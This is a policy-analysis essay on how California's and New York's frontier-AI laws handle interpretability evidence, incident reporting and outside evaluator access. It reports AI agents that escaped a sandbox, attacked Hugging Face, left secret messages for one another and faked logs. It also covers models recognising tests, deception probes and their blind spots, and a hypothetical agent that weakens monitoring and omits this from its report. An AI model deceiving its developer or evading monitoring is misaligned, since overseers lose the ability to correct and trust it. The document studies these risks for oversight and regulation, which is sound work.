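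That falls short of the standard in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on earlier cards from Anthropic and OpenAI and safety reports from Google and Meta. By that standard, a reader should be able to follow how a measured behaviour leads to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the remaining risk. The statutes require only summaries of assessments and results, which a company can provide without explaining how one led to the other.

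### OpenAI, Google and xAI

The other companies' practice is easiest to see in the models just before GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, though the reports for these two current models may differ. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the evidence as benchmarks and expert-led testing. In one test, the model found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that broke out of a browser's sandbox. For a capability like this, a successful attack is better evidence than anything in the model's activations. OpenAI's own summary, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, also describes results in terms of behaviour, such as how safely the model responds to harmful requests.

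On alignment, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. This resembles what Anthropic measured in its coding exercises, but OpenAI's evidence is text the model wrote, so it counts as behavioural testing. If GPT-6 Astra were like Fable 5, whose awareness of grading rarely appeared in its written reasoning, a count of written cases would miss most of the model's awareness of grading.

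Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that several of the card's claims remain unjustified, including one about the model's inability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. If that claim is wrong, reading the model's reasoning would be a weaker check, and evidence from activations would be more useful.

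xAI states its approach plainly. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assesses the model "by measuring safety-relevant behaviors" related to malicious use and loss of control. It then describes a separate assessment of dual-use capabilities, such as help with weapons and hacking, "in accordance with" its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. Only the second assessment has that label. xAI could argue that the loss-of-control tests are therefore voluntary, though it would be an odd argument, since evading the developer's control is one of the law's three catastrophic scenarios.

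According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, the company publishes the full results of its evaluations in safety reports and summarises them in separate model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. Interpretability would be most useful for misalignment, but an exploratory method is easier to leave out of the formal assessment, because Google could say that it was still learning how to measure the risk and had not yet relied on the results.

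### The 43 per cent figure under the statute

The first condition to check for the Mythos 5.2 finding is whether the model is above the compute threshold. Anthropic hasn't said, though Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the separate names don't complicate the count. If Nesov is wrong, the whole card is voluntary.

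Anthropic is a large frontier developer and released a new model to the public on 9 November, so California's reporting duty applied that day. New York's law was not yet in force, but it would apply to a similar release in January 2027.

It is harder to say whether the finding was part of an assessment under the framework. Anthropic tested the previous version for catastrophic risks under both its voluntary RSP and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers loss of control and sabotage. If the company approached version 5.2 in the same way, the law probably requires it to summarise its judgement that alignment risk was low. The 43 per cent figure affects how far anyone can trust the behavioural tests behind that judgement.

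Anthropic could reply that the white-box analysis was part of a broader study of the model's character. That study also covers matters such as honesty, most of which have nothing to do with 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The reply would work for much of the alignment chapter. It's less convincing for evaluation awareness if the company also cites evaluation awareness as a reason for being less confident in its risk conclusion.

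Even if the finding is reportable, the lawful summary could be very short. Something like this would probably be enough:

> We assessed the risk that the model evades our control, using behavioural tests and an analysis of its internal activations. We judged the risk to be low. The model often recognised that it was in a test, which reduces our confidence in this result.

These three sentences cover the assessment and its result but omit the figure, the scale and the comparison with earlier models. The relevant passage of the Fable 5 card alone took up six pages, according to Digital Applied's page references.

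A company might cut the summary further, to "We assessed the risk of loss of control and judged it to be low." Neither law defines "summary", so this might pass as a description of the result, though it hardly summarises the assessment. It could also mislead if the company knew of a serious reason to doubt its tests. The ban on misleading statements is probably a better reason to keep the third sentence than the reporting duty.

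New York's law wouldn't require a longer summary than California's. The words "in detail" apply to the framework, not the release report, and the requirements for the report follow California's almost word for word. California's law also encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice, but that sentence isn't binding, and New York's law omits it. Even if Anthropic's white-box chapters became the accepted standard, a company that published a three-sentence summary would still comply in both states.

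### Redacting a probe or a list of features

A company may redact its release reports under the same rule that covers its safety framework, and it must likewise justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. It may redact for secrecy, for safety, or to comply with another federal or state law. The redaction clauses don't require advance approval. If a company removed too much, the attorney general would have to argue that the published document didn't comply.

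For the nerve-agent probe, the case for redaction varies a lot between details:

| Detail | Possible ground | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| That the probe exists and what it detects | Public safety | Weak, since most attackers will expect some monitoring |
| Passages used to train it | Public safety | Strong if they contain technical instructions |
| The layer, the learned numbers and the alert threshold | Trade secrets or cybersecurity | Strong, above all if someone could obtain the model's weights |
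| How often it misses a dangerous conversation overall | Public safety | Moderate at best, since one average says little about how to evade it |
| Which kinds of wording it misses | Public safety or cybersecurity | Strong, because this is close to a set of instructions for evasion |

A company can't redact a high miss rate just because it is embarrassing, but it could argue that publishing the number would encourage people to keep trying to evade detection.

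A list of features is usually less sensitive. Knowing that a model has a feature called "avoiding suspicion" doesn't tell an attacker how to keep it inactive. Anthropic would also find it hard to claim trade secret protection for feature names it had already published. It would have a stronger claim for the full dictionary, including the examples that activate each feature and each feature's effect on the output, because competitors could learn from its methods.

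A company may never need the redaction rule for this material. The law requires only a summary, so the company can leave details out when it writes the report. Because it then removes nothing from the document, it doesn't have to justify the gap or keep a fuller version. The rule matters more if a company writes a full account of its assessment and then publishes it with passages blacked out. Readers would learn more from that document than from a three-sentence summary, because they could at least see that something was missing.

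Latham & Watkins warn that developers will have to balance the new duties against the risk of revealing intellectual property, and advise them to review documents carefully before publication. Outsiders already have trouble checking what companies publish, and findings from activations are even harder to check than benchmark results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because the results depended on internal testing systems and proprietary methods.

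### Before and after January 2026

If SB 53 had led companies to publish interpretability findings, the findings should appear in system cards from January 2026 onwards, but Anthropic started earlier. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed the bill, and said its safety evaluations included techniques from mechanistic interpretability for the first time. Researchers found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often when they suppressed the patterns associated with recognising a test, and they must have done this work before the bill became law.

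Anthropic has expanded its white-box reporting since then, but it had reasons to do so apart from SB 53. It had promised such findings in its voluntary roadmap, and its models were getting better at recognising tests. The law may have added some pressure, though much shorter reports could have met its requirements.

xAI has mostly changed its terminology. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) reports evaluations of model behaviours under the headings of malicious use and loss of control, following the company's Risk Management Framework. The April 2026 card keeps both headings and the behavioural approach but refers to a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a name close to the law's own term. This suggests that xAI adapted its documents to the statute without changing the kind of evidence it reports.

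Companies also differed widely in how much they reported before the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) rated the detail on biological and chemical risks as high for Claude Opus 4, with at least ten evaluations, and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found no evaluations of these risks for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Anthropic already exceeded the minimum that SB 53 sets, so any effect of the law should be easier to see at companies that published less or published late.

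Google is the best example. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics quoted in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) saw this as a breach of its public commitments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, still promised the detailed technical report only after the models became generally available. By November, Google was publishing a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) said it contained more essential information than earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) followed in February.

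Most of Google's improvement therefore came after Newsom signed SB 53 but before it took effect. The company may have been preparing for the law, but it was also responding to criticism and to new European rules, and the documents don't show how much each of these contributed. Under the law, California could now seek a penalty of up to $1 million if Google released a frontier model as it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks before publishing the report.

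## Internal-use summaries and incident reports

Both states also collect information that the public doesn't see. Large frontier developers must submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Neither duty requires a company to examine a model's internals. But one kind of incident depends on whether a model deceived its developer, and the model's activations may provide the earliest evidence of that. A company that never examines them may therefore find and report fewer incidents.

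### Summaries of internal use

A developer may use a new model inside the company long before releasing it, so a report published at release can come too late to warn anyone about that period. The internal-use summaries can provide earlier warning, because developers normally send them every three months.

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and so does New York's law. This duty is broader than the one for release reports, which covers only assessments made under the company's framework. Suppose researchers at the company with the deception probe run the probe on a month of internal coding work to judge whether the company's agents could escape its control. That study is an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use even if the framework never mentions it, so the state should get a summary. A general paper on how the model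 represents deception probably isn't such an assessment.

A company that assessed nothing in a given quarter has nothing to summarise. Its framework must provide for some assessment of internal-use risk, but one a year might be enough. An internal-use summary can also be as short as one in a release report and, unlike with a release report, no outsider would notice. The ban on misleading statements still applies, since neither law limits it to public statements.

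Developers submit the summaries confidentially in both states. California's legislature said that making the information public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality also lets a company tell the state which kinds of deception its interpretability probe misses, information it would have good reason to redact from a public document.

### What counts as an incident

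The two laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

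Only the last of these, the deception clause, can apply before anyone has suffered harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* leaves out the clause, describing reportable incidents as only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Interpretability matters most for this clause. When people have died, a company doesn't need to examine a model's activations to know that something went wrong, although the activations might later help explain why.

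The deception clause has several elements, and behaviour can prove some of them better than others:

| Element | Evidence from behaviour | What internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques | Often enough, if its account of its work contradicts the logs | Signs that the account was more than a mistake |
| It used them against its developer | Enough, since records show whom it misled | Little |
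| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Sometimes enough, from what it did or wrote in its reasoning | Evidence of purpose when the reasoning omits it |
| No evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour | Enough, from the company's own records | Nothing |
| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Partial, from the model's access and actions | Signs of whether the same thing happens in other tasks |

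An agent might tell staff that it ran every safety test when it ran only half, either because it lost track or because it is hiding a failure. If "deceptive" means likely to mislead, as it generally does in consumer law, the false statement is enough, and the logs prove it was false. If the word implies intent, somebody has to show that the model had the true figure available and gave a different one. A probe could help show this, but its usefulness would be limited by its training examples.

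The words "to subvert" point more clearly to a purpose. They also suggest that a failed attempt counts, because the clause doesn't require the model to succeed. To investigate the purpose, researchers could suppress whatever activation pattern marks the presence of a monitor and run the task again. If the agent now reports the missing tests, the monitor was probably part of the reason for the false statement. In a behavioural version, researchers would tell the agent that nobody is monitoring it and compare the results. This is easier to run and to explain to a regulator, but it works only if the agent believes what it is told.

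The risk element is probably the hardest to satisfy. Neither law specifies the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, or how large an increase is material. A false report about tests on a company's lunch menu app would clearly not qualify, but one about tests on software that supervises thousands of agents might, because evading the developer's control is one of the three catastrophic scenarios. Evidence from a model's internals could matter here if it showed the same pattern across many tasks, since a general tendency is more dangerous than an isolated behavior.

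### The Hugging Face attack

California has already had to apply the definition to a real case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents found a flaw that gave them internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the test answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR found in an independent report that agents had also left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

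Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED says this is because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's text only weakly supports that explanation. The exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and it covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed this evaluation to measure hacking, and faking activity logs looks a lot like a deceptive technique against the company's monitoring.

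The office would have a stronger argument on the risk element. It could reasonably conclude that agents cheating on a test had not demonstrated a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Others could just as reasonably disagree, since hundreds of agents had escaped the company's control and attacked another business. Snow's reported remark doesn't identify which element was missing. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

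The known evidence of deception in this case came from messages and logs, so investigators didn't need activations to find it. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. A probe might have flagged the agents sooner, but confirming that would require running one on the same activity. If faked logs and a real victim don't meet the state's threshold, a probe alert by itself is very unlikely to.

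### A probe alert on normal-looking work

On Monday 3 May 2027, both laws are in force, and the company with the deception probe is running it on agents that write code for internal use. The probe responds strongly while one agent is updating the software that monitors other agents. The new code passes its tests, and the agent's summary of the change looks normal. The agent is doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply.

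The alert alone doesn't establish an incident. The law requires the model to have used a deceptive technique, and an activation pattern with no misleading output is hardly a technique. The alert may also be false. Suppose the agents complete a million tasks a month, ten of which involve real deception, and the probe catches nine of those ten. If it also responds to one in every thousand honest tasks, it produces about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alert is real is then

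9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

A week later, on 10 May, a reviewer finds that the update would have left some of the agents' activity unmonitored and that the agent's summary didn't mention this. The summary is now an output that could mislead the developer, and it would have helped weaken monitoring. The omission could still be a mistake. The probe's response is the main reason to doubt that, so evidence from internals could affect the legal conclusion in this case. The company would strengthen its case by repeating the task with small changes and checking whether both the omission and the probe's response recur.

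It is unclear whether the event meets the risk element. The monitoring software covers agents throughout the company, which suggests a material increase in risk, but the reviewer caught the change before anyone used it. On 14 May the company's safety committee decides that the event qualifies.

Both states define an incident the same way, so an event that qualifies in one also qualifies in the other. California allows 15 days to report from "discovering" the incident, while New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, allows 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

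| If the clock starts with | California deadline | New York deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The probe alert, 3 May | 18 May | 6 May |
| The reviewer's finding, 10 May | 25 May | 13 May |
| The committee's decision, 14 May | 29 May | 17 May |

In New York, the clock probably starts on 10 May, because the company then has the facts on which the committee later relies. Its report would then be due on 13 May, the day before the committee decides. The "reasonable belief" wording thus brings the duty forward, and a company can't postpone it by scheduling the meeting later. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it concluded that one had occurred. The attorney general could answer that the company discovered it on learning the facts, and the rule that courts construe SB 53 liberally would support that answer. If the hack had been reportable, the same dispute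 could have arisen over what OpenAI noticed in May 2026.

The alert on 3 May probably doesn't trigger the reporting deadline in either state, because so few alerts are real. That could change as probes improve. If the probe flagged only one honest task in a million, about nine alerts would be real for each false one, and the company could reasonably believe at once that the agent was deceiving it. The company would still need grounds to believe that the other elements were present, but it would have less time to investigate before New York's deadline began to run.

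The company can file early without committing to a conclusion it can't yet support, because both states let developers amend a report when they learn more. The separate 24-hour duty to warn the police or another suitable authority wouldn't apply, because nothing in the May example suggests an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If the reviewer had found nothing wrong with the code, there would probably be no incident to report. The investigation might still count as an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, particularly if the company used it to decide whether the agents were safe to keep running. In that case it belongs in the next summary to the state.

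### Companies that don't look

A second company has the same kind of agent but no probe. The agent makes the same change and writes the same summary, and nobody inspects the code. This company doesn't have to report an incident, because it hasn't discovered one or learned any facts that would support a reasonable belief that one occurred. Neither law extends the reporting duty to incidents that a company should have discovered.

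The first company must now file a report, could be penalized if it files late, and may have to answer questions. The second looks safer to the state because it has reported less. The deterrent is probably modest, since the reports are confidential and an incident isn't in itself a violation. Most developers would also want to know if an agent was weakening their monitoring. But a legal department could advise against running an experimental probe on all internal work until its error rate was known, especially given New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

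The framework duty best addresses this concern. A large developer must describe how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and New York requires the description to be detailed. Since deception of the developer is one of those incidents, a company has to explain how it would notice. If it relies on reading transcripts, it should say so, and knowledgeable readers could then see that it has no method for catching a model whose transcripts look innocent. The attorney general could also seek a penalty if the company didn't carry out the checks it described. The separate requirement to address models that circumvent oversight adds some pressure.

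This makes a weak method easier to see but doesn't prohibit it. A developer could comply in California with a framework that accurately describes reviewing one transcript in every thousand. New York requires detail that would expose more of the weakness, but it doesn't require a better method. The answer also doesn't work for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, which must report incidents but don't need a framework. The gap remains, though it is smaller for the companies that run the most agents.

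### What the reports contain

Both states require an incident report to include four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. Developers don't have to say how they discovered the incident, so the states won't automatically learn whether probes find things that transcript reviews miss. The company in the May example would probably have to mention its probe among the reasons, because without it the agent's omission looks like an ordinary mistake. A company with clearer behavioural evidence could leave its probe out.

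The Cal OES public page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. It quotes the statute on the three-month schedule but has no guidance on what "deceptive techniques" or "discovering" means and no figures on submissions. New York's office must set up similar channels and could clarify these terms through its rulemaking power.

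Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack to the state. The agencies must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider's report would almost never contain evidence from a model's activations.

### Who can read them

Incident reports in California are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025), a California news organisation, notes that even these recipients may get redacted versions.

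California protects internal-use summaries more tightly than New York does. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the clause on passing reports to other officials doesn't mention them. New York's office can share both the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. A summary of a probe study might therefore reach the attorney general, who enforces the law, in New York but stay within the receiving agency in California.

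New York's law appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts from disclosure any report on internal-use risk made under section 1421, but the duty to send internal-use summaries is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the section that contains the duty, so New York probably copied the exemption but moved the duty. Someone could use the mismatch to request a summary under New York's freedom of information law. The request would probably fail, because the act also provides for developers to submit the summaries confidentially, but the legislature could easily remove the doubt.

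### The aggregate reports and the figures so far

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's listing, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no report filed yet. New York's first report is due from 1 January 2028. It can also include anything the New York office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could discuss how companies detect deception. California's law requires only information about the incidents.

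A low count in either report could mean that models rarely deceive their developers, that companies rarely catch them, or that the legal threshold excludes most of what companies do catch. Readers also won't learn which models or companies were involved, so they won't be able to check whether developers that use probes report more.

No official count of incident reports or internal-use summaries appears to be public as of early December 2026. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In December 2025, before the law took effect, Rishi Bommasani told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies in a recent Stanford study regularly reported incidents.

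A much larger figure comes from a lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations.

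Those 80 events may not be critical safety incidents, since a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury or also fits another part of the definition. But they show how much can happen inside a company without triggering a report. Ziosi et al. write in the Carnegie report that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They list how to sort that information among the state's early decisions. For deception, a useful first step would be to record how each company discovered it.

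## Outside evaluators and their access to model internals

Neither state requires a company to let outsiders test its models or examine their activations. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties, and must summarise in each transparency report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless gave several outside teams unusually deep access under private agreements. The agreement most clearly about model internals is between OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire, and OpenAI could probably leave it out of its transparency reports.

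### The third-party clauses

The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the framework to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check whether mitigations work. It also requires the transparency report to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". California imposes the same duties, except that only New York requires the framework to describe the use of third parties "in detail".

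The word "extent" seems to require more than a yes-or-no answer, but some summaries of the California law reduce the duty to one. The law firm ZwillGen describes the duty as disclosing "whether" third-party evaluators were involved, and an analysis of the bill from the California Legislature uses the same word. If a company wrote only "METR evaluated this model before release", readers wouldn't know whether METR had access to the weights for a month or spent an afternoon reading the company's own risk report.

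Neither law defines "third-party evaluator" or sets a test of independence. A contractor would apparently count as one even if the developer paid for the work and could block publication.

### Four levels of access

An evaluator's access to the model itself can stop at four points, and each level normally includes the ones above it in this table:

| Access to | What an evaluator can do | What remains unknown |
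|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Ask for dangerous help, stage a chance to cheat, count the results | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test |
| Written reasoning | Search for plans, excuses and mentions of being tested | Anything that influenced the answer but that the model didn't write down |
| Activations | Fit probes, compare them with the written reasoning and, if the company allows changes, steer the model | What the model would do after further training |
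| Weights | Trace circuits in full, or fine-tune a copy to recover hidden abilities | How the company trained the model and monitors it |

Suppose the company with the deception probe asks an outside team to check it. With only the model's outputs and written reasoning, the team can look for deception but can't evaluate the probe. With the model's activations, the team can run its own examples of deception through the model and count how many the probe misses. The company might instead share something easier to provide, such as the probe's scores on examples the company chose. The team would then depend on the company's choice of examples, which is where a probe is most likely to go wrong, even though the arrangement would look like access to internals.

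A company can let outside evaluators study a model's internals without handing over the weights. It can run their experiments on its own computers and return the results, or let them work in a secure room. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to control this access, but a weaker reason to refuse it altogether.

Stephen Casper and colleagues set out the main argument for deeper access in January 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that auditors with access to a model's weights, activations and gradients can attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also wanted auditors to see material outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. They concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had, because nobody can interpret an audit's result without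 knowing that. This recommendation bears directly on the state laws.

Later evidence only partly supports the case for giving outside evaluators access to model internals. Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a hidden objective supports it, but results were less favourable on AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark of 56 models that researchers had trained to hide a behaviour. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but an automated investigator did best with tools that needed only the model's outputs. Both studies used fairly small models with planted behaviours, so neither shows what an auditor would need to catch a capable model that was hiding something it hadn't been trained to hide.

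Some of the most useful access does not involve model internals. METR recently stress-tested the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. In three weeks, two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when they started, which probing the model's internals would not have revealed.

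Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits from wider access, but it is right about the timing. Even full access to the weights in the last week before release would reveal little about what the model did inside the company in the preceding months.

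### The missing audits

According to a California State Assembly analysis, committee amendments to California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo an annual third-party audit of their compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Neither the version of SB 53 that Newsom signed nor the final RAISE Act includes such a requirement.

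An audit of that kind would have covered interpretability work only where a company had promised to do it. An auditor at the company with the deception probe would have asked for records showing that staff ran the probe on every new frontier model. The auditor wouldn't have needed the activations or had to judge whether the probe worked well, but would have found any skipped check from the records, without a whistleblower.

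Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that legislators from both parties in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills with third-party audits, including Michigan's House Bill 4668. Illinois has since produced SB 315, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) grouped in June with "recent and pending state laws" and which the AEI report counts as enacted. One version of a federal bill would have overridden state rules on third-party audits, among other things, and its sponsor listed SB 315 beside the California and New York laws. Neither of those laws requires an audit, so SB 315 probably does. A duty to hire an auditor doesn't in itself entitle the auditor to see a model's activations, which depends on what the statute lets the auditor request.

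### What companies arranged in 2026

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In September, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

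On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners who work inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to what they publish. It can't veto publication, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

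"Employee-like" access doesn't necessarily include access to activations. Most employees of an AI company have no reason to handle a model's internals, and good security means limiting the number who can. A METR researcher could repeat the measurement behind the 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 with the permissions of an Anthropic interpretability researcher, but not with those of a policy analyst.

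OpenAI followed a month later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access on 12 September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the scope of three of them. The fourth, the non-profit research lab Transluce, described its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

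| Assessor | Subject | Access described | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs | Model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |
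| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a further test of its monitoring planned | Checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Published by METR, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts | One report, on released models only |

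Goodfire's scope is the only one in the table that mentions model internals, but the others could still involve them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one stage of training, so access to checkpoints might mean access to everything inside the model, or it might mean only the ability to send prompts. Apollo also gets the tools and computing power it needs for independent tests. One claim it will check is that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, and activations would be valuable evidence for that check.

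OpenAI keeps a good deal of control. Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit because outsiders know least about those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot, and it will report which access requests OpenAI declined.

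Apollo's team of six has four months for its work with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work was an essential part of the deal.

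Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to study training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to make models safer. This work may well do more practical good than another report, but it gives the public little independent evidence about the models.

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies.

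### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report gives some idea of what outsiders can conclude with different amounts of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers had taken on the work before Anthropic announced the new access, and they used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

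The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version.

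Reviewers in this position can test an argument but not the measurements behind it. If a company reports that its probe found no sign of deception, they can ask whether that result supports the company's conclusion and whether the probe's training examples were realistic, but they can't rerun the probe or train a better one. The October review is therefore good evidence of how well Anthropic argued its case, but it doesn't independently check any interpretability result in the report.

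METR had much more information to work with in November than in May. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk, but that review assessed the quality of the argument, not whether a threshold had been reached.

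METR had better evidence for its November review than for its October one, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see all of the October assessment, which relied on Anthropic's account, but not the best evidence behind the November conclusions. The same could easily happen with interpretability, where a convincing finding might depend on details of a model that its developer wants to keep secret.

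The statutory rule on redactions covers only documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law, so it doesn't apply to METR's reviews, which are its own documents. Readers know about the redactions in those reviews only because METR secured the right to mention them.

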